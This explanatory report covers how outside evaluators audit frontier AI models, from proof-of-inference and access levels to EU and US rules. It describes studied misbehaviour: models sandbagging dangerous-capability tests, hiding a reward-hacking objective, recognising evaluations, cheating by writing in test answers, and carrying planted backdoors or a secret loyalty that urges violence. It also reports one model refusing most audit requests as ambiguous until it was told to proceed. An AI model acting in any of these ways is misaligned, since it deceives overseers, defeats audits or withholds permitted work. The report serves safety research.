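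The speed of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, which draws on the technical report. The chip handled 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, prompts included, in 223 seconds. In the main test, each proof checked only one token of the reply. The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply, which took no measurable extra time and came to about 39 checked tokens a second.

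Producing the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the requests normally. A provider would be unlikely to prove every answer at that rate, but an audit might not require it to. FlashProve makes its proofs after the answer has gone out, so an evaluator could wait until the provider had answered and then pick requests to check at random. At the measured ratios, proving one request in 1,000 would add less than 10 percent to the chip time. A provider that used the wrong model for 1 percent of its answers would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 random checks. Because the proof comes later, however, a customer could act on a tampered answer before the check exposes it.

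The prototype cannot yet do this for a commercial service. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists its main restrictions. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, while people routinely give commercial models far longer documents. It works only on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and only when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually choose randomly among likely tokens. Anthropic has not announced plans to deploy the prototype.

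The software could also contain mistakes. The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. People still have to compare them by hand. The Orange Book's evaluators faced a similar problem with source code and object code.

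Even a perfect proof would establish only that certain weights produced a certain answer from a certain input. The weights could contain a back door, and every proof would still pass. The customer needs the full input to check the proof, so a provider that hides its system prompt would have to reveal the prompt or prove something more complicated. A filter that replaces the model's answer with a refusal would need its own proof.

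Anthropic suggests using such proofs to show that somebody looked for a fault and did not find one. A developer might prove that a named model had used at least a million tokens to search a software update for security holes and had reported none. At FlashProve's measured speeds, proving this would take one H100 a few hours, if the search fitted within the prototype's limits. Customers would know that the search happened, but they would still have to judge whether the model was good enough to find any holes and whether the developer had asked it the right questions.

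## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Even if a developer gives an evaluator a fixed version of its model, promises not to close the account, and proves which weights produced each answer, the evaluator can still only send prompts and read the replies. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for a safety audit, and have begun to test it by hiding a flaw in a model and comparing which auditors find it. In several of these tests, access to the weights helped auditors less than the arguments for white-box access would suggest.

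### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss failures they didn't anticipate. Without further assumptions, no finite number of requests can guarantee anything about the untried inputs, so a black-box test can prove that a fault exists but not that the system has none.

An auditor who finds a fault from outside also learns little about its cause. The auditor can ask a language model why it gave a bad answer, but its explanation tends not to match the reasoning that produced the answer. The developer can train the model on the bad examples, but this may correct those examples without fixing the underlying problem.

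An auditor with the weights can search for faults more efficiently, because the gradient calculation used in training can also show how to change an input so that the model behaves worse. If an image model's input is 1,000 numbers, an auditor without the weights has to nudge each number in turn to find out which changes matter, which takes about 1,000 requests. An auditor with the weights can find this out for all 1,000 numbers with one calculation. The advantage is smaller for language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

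The weights might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. Black-box tests can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal values were still imperfect in 2024, and that extending a thorough analysis beyond simple tasks was an unsolved problem.

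Cen and Alur argue that an auditor has to query the finished model to find out what the public will encounter. The training data cannot show how the model will behave, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the architecture and settings. The training code and the architecture without its weights cannot show this either. Cen and Alur compare querying the model to crash-testing a car, and having access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Like a crash test, a query can cover a situation that has not happened yet.

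Cen and Alur add that models are easier to audit reliably than people. They consider a model's answers to an auditor certain to match its behaviour in practice, whereas recruiters who know they are being checked for discrimination can misreport whom they would hire. This assumption is reasonable for a program that scores job applications, but it fails for a model that can recognise a test.

The two papers disagree more about what an auditor should demand than about the facts. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient, and they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. If the auditor presumes that a model complies with a rule, only strong evidence against the model will change the verdict. Clean results cannot confirm compliance, because a hypothesis test can reject its starting assumption but never establish it. The developer gains nothing by handing over more evidence.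 If the auditor instead presumes that the model breaks the rule, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption, which gives it a reason to open its records or its weights.

Limited access is also a problem for investigators after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator and warns that conclusions based on black-box access deserve less confidence.

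### What 10,000 clean tests can show

A run of clean tests puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. Suppose each random request has a probability p of producing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The upper limit is therefore the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

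After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than 0.03 percent of the time. A service that answers a billion requests a day could stay within this limit and still fail up to 300,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure, which is as many requests as the service handles in three days.

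This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. A model might misbehave only when it reads a phrase found in one in ten billion ordinary requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing that phrase. The 0.03 percent limit would still be correct for ordinary requests, but it would not apply to requests from someone who knows the phrase and can send it at will.

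Testing also works only if the model treats a test like any other request. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request that it takes for a test and answers one in ten of the others. If it recognises every test, the auditor will see no failures, whether they run 10,000 tests or ten million. Volkswagen's cars passed repeated laboratory tests for a similar reason.

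An auditor could avoid this problem by sampling real customer requests, but only the provider has those. Access to the weights alone does not solve it, because the auditor still needs inputs to run the model on.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

Casper and colleagues' point about finite queries applies much more strongly to sabotage. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model to decide on loan applications. The model does well on applications the bank has set aside for testing. But the firm has planted a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, for example the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants who expect to be refused.

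Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any model of this kind. A tester who can only query the model would have no realistic chance of finding even one input where the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

White-box access can fail too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. This proof covers two simpler kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, but not today's language models. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even seeing those numbers afterwards would not help the auditor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further in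 one respect, describing backdoors that no test could detect, however much computing power the tester had.

Auditors have better prospects if the trainer can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), this type of backdoor dominates research on language models. If a model can learn from a set of examples which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour, an auditor can recover the same rule by training another model on equally many examples. Kaneko proved this for an auditor with full access to the model, and experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof. But the auditor first needs examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, which the weights do not provide.

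The hardest cases therefore call for access to the training process. The second backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would be impossible if an auditor chose the random numbers and could verify that the trainer had used them correctly. An auditor with only an API or a copy of the finished weights cannot do this.

### Two games with human auditors

These proofs establish what a determined saboteur could do. Researchers test how well auditors perform in practice through auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

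Anthropic researchers published the best-known auditing game in March 2025. They had trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective that was a form of reward hacking, which means chasing high scores in training instead of doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

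This result supports wider access but does not show which kind of access mattered. The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the lack of either could have caused its failure. Only one team had API-only access, so its failure could also be due to lack of skill or bad luck.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game with partners and published it in December 2025. The game tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is and so could appear safe on a test for dangerous abilities that it has. Taylor and colleagues describe a red team of three or four people that prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, and a blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

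| Round | Time for the blue team | Methods allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, five simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagging model |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes of the models' internal values | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, second phase, same models | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

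Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. In the first phase, the blue team suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team had relied mainly on black-box methods, and harmless oddities in the honest models' answers had looked suspicious.

The team had the weights throughout but made little use of them at first. It had trained probes, simple classifiers meant to detect a state such as deception from a model's internal values. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but probes also gave false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have improved the team's predictions somewhat.

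Permission to train the models helped more. When the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team realised that the model had been hiding its ability. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But the team became less sure about the other sandbagger, which it had caught in the first phase, and misclassified that model.

Time was also a factor. The team never trained one of the honest models, and it did not train the second sandbagger on the test where that model was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have classified both models correctly if it had done this training. Some mistakes would still have been hard to avoid, because training sometimes raised an honest model's scores too.

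An evaluator of dangerous abilities may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance, so the evaluator could train the model before measuring it. This does not necessarily require the weights, since a provider can offer fine-tuning through an API. But examples from other tests did not work, so the evaluator would need correct answers to the dangerous questions.

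### Secrets and hidden behaviours

Games between people are slow, and the same players cannot repeat a game after they learn the answer, so some researchers have replaced the human auditors with language models. In the largest of these experiments, black-box methods have performed better.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three sets of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secret was a word in one set, an encoded instruction in another, and the user's gender in the third. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

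The best tools were black-box. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These tools revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. They did badly on the secret word, and so did every other tool when the auditor asked about it directly.

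White-box tools also helped, but less. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model ranks as likely partway through its calculation. It could detect words associated with women while a model was refusing to say that the user was female. But a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its internal values may contain no trace of it. White-box tools did better on ordinary conversations, in which the models had to use the secret.

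AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

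| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access to internal values? | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has started, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
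| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all outperformed every white-box tool. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone.

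Skill seems to explain part of this. Without the second model to write prompts, the three leading black-box methods gave almost no benefit, and auditors who could use raw text didn't try it in two thirds of their investigations. Auditors also failed to make use of good white-box evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal values into features that people can interpret, picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

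In other cases the auditor did use such clues. A sparse autoencoder helped it identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations of one model, compared with 1 of 16 using conversation alone. But two of the black-box tools with a second model identified it in 15 of 16. None of the white-box tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write the user's message did help, because the users it imagined kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

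These results do not show that an ordinary API is enough. Cywiński and colleagues note that making a model write the user's message requires more than standard API access. Continuing raw text also requires control over how the model receives its input, which chat services usually don't give users. A developer could offer these methods to evaluators without revealing any weights, and this evidence suggests they would be more useful than many white-box tools.

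### Reading the training data

The successful teams in Anthropic's game had training data as well as weights. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) gives a better idea of what the data can add. Lamerton and Roger trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. In certain circumstances, a model would encourage users to commit extreme acts that favoured the politician, including violence. Otherwise it behaved normally.

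Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques on seven versions of the model. They gave the auditor three levels of information, the most detailed of which included the circumstances that set off the behaviour. None of about 3,150 attempts exposed the loyalty. When the auditor was told which politician to ask about, the best technique worked 17 percent of the time on one model, and most techniques did not work at all. Petri could not reliably distinguish models with the loyalty from ordinary ones either. Telling it both the politician and the circumstances did not solve this, because ordinary models then sometimes gave answers that looked loyal too.

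The loyalty was much easier to detect from the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. Its ratings identified harmful examples even in a data set where only 3.125 percent of the examples were harmful, although they became less precise as harmful examples became rarer. A random sample of 100 conversations from that data set would include at least one harmful example about 96 percent of the time.

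Here the training data made the difference, and an auditor did not have to know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods on these models, so the weights might have helped too. Their data set was very favourable to an auditor. If only 250 documents in 100 million were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 4,000 tries, so the auditor would have to screen the whole set. The developer would also have to hand over the real and complete data.

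### Small models with few inputs

Two studies from November 2026 tested a much stronger auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on much smaller models. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They had planted a relationship in some of the data, such as a sharp rise in risk once a laboratory value passed a threshold.

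When GPT-6 Astra could only read the weights as a list of numbers, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights it became unreliable. Liu and Yang then let it run calculations, giving it the network's weights in some attempts and only the network's predictions in others. It found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, whether or not it had the weights. In all six attempts, it also found that one network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65.

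The wording of the task also affected how often GPT-6 Astra declined it. Given a one-sentence general instruction, the model declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often on the grounds that the question was mathematically ambiguous. After Liu and Yang told it to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 requests.

In the second study in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a real trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models. They then made 24 copies, each with a planted flaw, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same copy, whose flaw was the smallest of its type. A program that Liu and Yang had written to look for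 these types of flaw found all 24. For two neural networks, they also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights, but this barely improved its description of what the networks computed.

This is good evidence that a capable auditor with enough queries may not need the weights of a small model, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of large language models. The stroke models had 25 inputs, many of them yes-or-no questions, and each underestimated group contained 6 to 13 percent of patients. A random sample of 100 patients would almost certainly include someone from a group that size. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a dangerous flaw might affect very few of them.

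### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these experiments need a flaw that the researchers already know about, and planting one can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. In an early draft of Cywiński and colleagues' study, white-box tools were very good at finding the secret word. The model had learned from so few examples, nearly all related to the word, that its internal values were biased towards it. The researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples for the final version and described the earlier success as unrealistic.

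Planted flaws can also favour black-box tools. AuditBench's best tool, which makes a model continue raw text, was right 86.6 percent of the time on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These models had been trained to produce text like those documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A flaw that arose by accident would probably have no documents describing it in the training data.

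It is unclear whether natural flaws would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers may have been harder to detect than models that start underperforming by accident, because the red team directly trained them to underperform. A model that reasoned about its strategy in writing might be easier to detect, but it might also resist further training, which the planted sandbaggers did not.

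The audits of the eight stroke models without planted flaws come closest to ordinary audits, in which nobody knows the answer beforehand. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of these models. It listed an average of 17.3 problems per audit, compared with 10 for the flawed copies. The first problem on its list passed Liu and Yang's check in 6 of the audits, and in 11 they could not find it in the model. Many of the other reports described real but small effects. A program could check most of the reports with further queries, but someone would still have to decide which of the real problems were dangerous.

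## Laws and standards on evaluators' access to AI models

An evaluator who wants to train a language model, control how it receives its input or read its training data needs more than an ordinary API account. In the European Union, a public authority can now order a developer to provide such access. California, New York and the White House have mostly left the decision to the developers.

### The European Union's power to demand access

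Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office first demands information from the developer of a general-purpose model, one that people can use for many different tasks. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole.

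The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access to an AI model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code access suits an ordinary program better than a model, because what a model has learned is in its weights, which Article 92 does not mention.

On July 20, 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which removes most of this doubt. It lists model weights separately from source code. Access may also cover the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can request all the access that the developer's own employees have, as well as access they don't have.

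The rules also address ways a developer could obstruct an evaluation while technically complying. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, which matters to an evaluator with thousands of tests to run. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluator's activity. Customers who test a model through an ordinary API don't have these protections.

Developers that do not comply with these powers face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it finds signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. But Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models without requiring it to, so a developer can release a model that the office has never examined. Access also goes only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, who must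 keep business secrets confidential, so universities and newspapers do not benefit directly.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers evaluations that developers arrange themselves. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice. A company can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and reasonable people can disagree about which of these a given model calls for.

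The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of some 2025 models had only one week. Even four weeks is short, given that NASA ran out of time with Toyota's code after four months. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that customers receive a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

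For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning. This access is better than a customer account because the evaluator can tell whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. Signatories must provide other material, such as training data and past test results, only where it is appropriate to the risk and the method.

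### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in those assessments. The law gives evaluators no right to test a model, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

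New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The plans published under both laws can help evaluators decide what to test, but evaluators still need the developer's permission to test anything beyond the public product.

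President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for outside assessment but creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a board committee oversees all of this.

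In December the companies each agreed to form an internal team, "hire an external auditor" and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

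Companies may therefore hire an auditor a month before they settle the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The dated commitments also don't specify what the auditor may examine. A company that opens its model weights to an auditor and one that provides only policy documents could both report by December 31 that they had hired an auditor.

### Three levels of access

A shared scale would make such differences visible. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the Code's three standards. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

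| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 ("best practice") | Queries to several versions, including one not trained to refuse; raw reasoning; filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, details of safeguards, company statements about its own tests | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
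| Access Level 2 ("state of the art") | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings for the model's tools | How capable the model is when someone works hard to bring an ability out, and how well safeguards survive a targeted attack |
| Access Level 3 ("more innovative") | Activations, gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator chooses | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | The best available estimate of the model's upper limits and hidden behaviour |

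The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, and the third gives them more. Charnock and colleagues think a minor update might need only Access Level 1, while a big jump in ability might need Access Level 2. They think companies can clearly provide Access Level 2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Casper and colleagues counted fine-tuning as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues later put ordinary fine-tuning at the grey-box level, because a company can offer it through an API without revealing weights. Judging by the sandbagging game, evaluators could gain a lot from fine-tuning access.

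The case for ranking white-box access highest is weaker for some faults. The best tools in AuditBench needed control over the model's input but did not need the weights, and none of the three access levels lists this control. An evaluator who negotiated only for the listed access could obtain gradients and still be unable to use those tools.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for how much confidence an audit of a whole AI company deserves. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes outside audits of AI companies. Access is one factor in the scale, along with time, staff interviews and the auditor's independence. At the highest level, inspired by arms control agreements, an audit's findings should be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat.

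| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance Level 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, raw reasoning and token scores; company statements | A stated set of tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; false statements |
| Assurance Level 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; incident records; interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the cases checked | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
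| Assurance Level 3, high | Years; white-box access to every model; training data; records of computing use; authority to examine anything | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| Assurance Level 4, very high | Continuous checks; inspected hardware; surprise visits; several independent teams | The company is keeping to a restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

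The two scales do not match exactly. An auditor at Assurance Level 1 gets the model's scores for possible next tokens, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve token probabilities for Access Level 2. A company advertising a "level 1" evaluation would have to say which scale it meant.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at Assurance Level 1, $1 million or more at Level 2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. These sums are small for the largest AI companies, so cost is a poor reason for them to refuse a Level 2 audit. Levels 3 and 4 are more doubtful because methods for auditing at those levels are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected Level 3 to become feasible in early 2027 at best and Level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

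They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, much as IBM's customers were no longer running the rated version of MVS once they installed a fix. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Secrecy would then count against companies, which would give them the incentive that Cen and Alur wanted.

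### A biological weapons claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no serious help with making a biological weapon. An evaluator writes 200 private questions about problems that usually defeat amateurs. Specialists answer 70 percent of them correctly, and students with a search engine answer 30 percent. The evaluator decides that a score close to the specialists' would count as serious help.

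An evaluator with a customer account sees the model refuse 195 of the questions. The refusals are useful evidence about the model's safeguards but reveal almost nothing about its knowledge, which matters if somebody gets past those safeguards.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator turns off the filters and questions a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. This version gets 35 percent right, slightly better than the students. The evaluator can report that, with the safeguards off, four weeks of questioning found no serious help. But the questions may have been badly phrased, or the model may have recognised a test and deliberately underperformed. Its raw reasoning might reveal a plan to do so, although a model need not write such a plan down.

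At Access Level 2, the evaluator trains the model on 20 of the questions with correct answers, then tests it on the other 180. If the score rises to 68 percent, the claim is in serious doubt, because the model probably knew much of the material already; 20 answers could hardly teach it the rest. If the score stays near 35 percent, it is much less likely that the model was holding back. However, where the developer offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure, a criminal could not repeat the training, so a high score would better indicate the danger if the weights were stolen than the danger from the product today.

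Token probabilities make the measurement steadier. Suppose a test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model picks the right answer 90 percent of the time on half of them and 30 percent of the time on the rest, for an expected score of 60 percent. Asking each question once adds random variation. The variance for a question with probability p is p(1 − p), which averages (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15 here. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.027, so the score will typically vary by about 2.7 points between runs. An evaluator who reads the probabilities directly gets 60 percent every time. Asking each question 50 times would give nearly the same result, so this access mostly saves time.

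At Access Level 3, the evaluator can also look for the source of the knowledge. If the developer says it removed dangerous virology papers before training, the evaluator can check this against the breakdown of the training data. The evaluator can also search the activations for signs of the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. If none of this raises the score, the evaluator can report that a determined attempt to bring out the ability failed, which is good evidence for the claim but not proof.

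Brundage and colleagues' scale covers the broader claim that none of the company's models gives serious help. At Assurance Level 1, the auditor would examine one system over a few weeks and take the company's word for most other things. At Assurance Level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own biology tests, confirm that managers followed the release rules, and compare the tested model's statistical signature with that of the model customers use. The auditor could still miss a second model used only by staff if the company did not disclose it.

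An Assurance Level 3 audit covers every model and checks the company's computing records for undisclosed training. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 99 percent of them, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too few to train a large new model from scratch but more than enough to fine-tune the safeguards out of an existing one. To support a claim about biological weapons that covers the whole company, an audit would therefore have to detect runs far smaller than those that computing records catch best. Assurance Level 4 is meant to detect even relatively small hidden runs, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

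### What a leak could cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving evaluators deep access. The weights are the most valuable thing they own, and a trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could run the model without filters and fine-tune it, and the developer could not switch the copy off.

Trade secrets can leak even if no one steals a model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that token probabilities can reveal a model's dimensions. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing and training as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons.

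Evaluations of dangerous abilities can produce dangerous knowledge. The version of a model that answers everything is the most useful one both for testing a claim about biological weapons and for a malicious evaluator. Transcripts of the tests may contain correct answers to dangerous questions, and notes on how the evaluator got past a filter could teach others to do the same.

An evaluator can use the weights without taking a copy, so these risks do not rule out deep access. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers, and Charnock and colleagues think similar safeguards can manage the remaining risks. They concede that a company may lack staff with the time or experience to set up these safeguards.

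### Access without a copy

The oldest arrangement is to have evaluators examine confidential material where it is kept. Experts in the Toyota litigation read the company's source code in a secure room, and an AI company can similarly provide computers that it monitors and that cannot connect to outside devices. It can issue accounts that expire, limit each person to the files they need, and record who opens which files. Firms planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where that data would create a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator could likewise have one team read the training records and another test the model.

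On-site work protects the company better than it protects the evaluator's test questions. Staff who monitor the evaluator's screen to prevent theft can also learn the questions, and could train the next model to pass the test.

Remote white-box tools let evaluators work from their own offices. The evaluator sends an instruction, such as "record the activations for these prompts", and the developer's servers carry it out and return the result. The weights stay on the servers, but that alone does not make the arrangement safe, because activations can reveal the weights.

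When a step inside a model multiplies its input by a table of weights, an evaluator who sees enough inputs and outputs can calculate the weights. For example, if a table of four weights turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 5), its first column is 3 and 5. The output for (0, 1) gives the second column. A step with 10,000 input numbers and 10,000 output numbers has 100 million weights, but 10,000 sufficiently different inputs are enough to determine them all. Each token of text provides one input, so about 7,500 words could be enough. The developer can prevent this by returning less data. To test whether a probe detects deception, for instance, the server can run the probe and return only one score for each prompt.

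Secure hardware can protect both sides at once. Some chips can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the owner of the computer should be unable to read. An evaluation would run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and each of them checks it.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it with a secret key built into the hardware.
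3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the agreed program. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator the encrypted questions.
4. The chip decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. For the 200 biology questions, the program could output only a list of which answers were right and wrong. The list would take up 25 bytes, too few to hide a copy of the model. The dangerous answers would also stay inside the enclave, if the program can mark them without human help.

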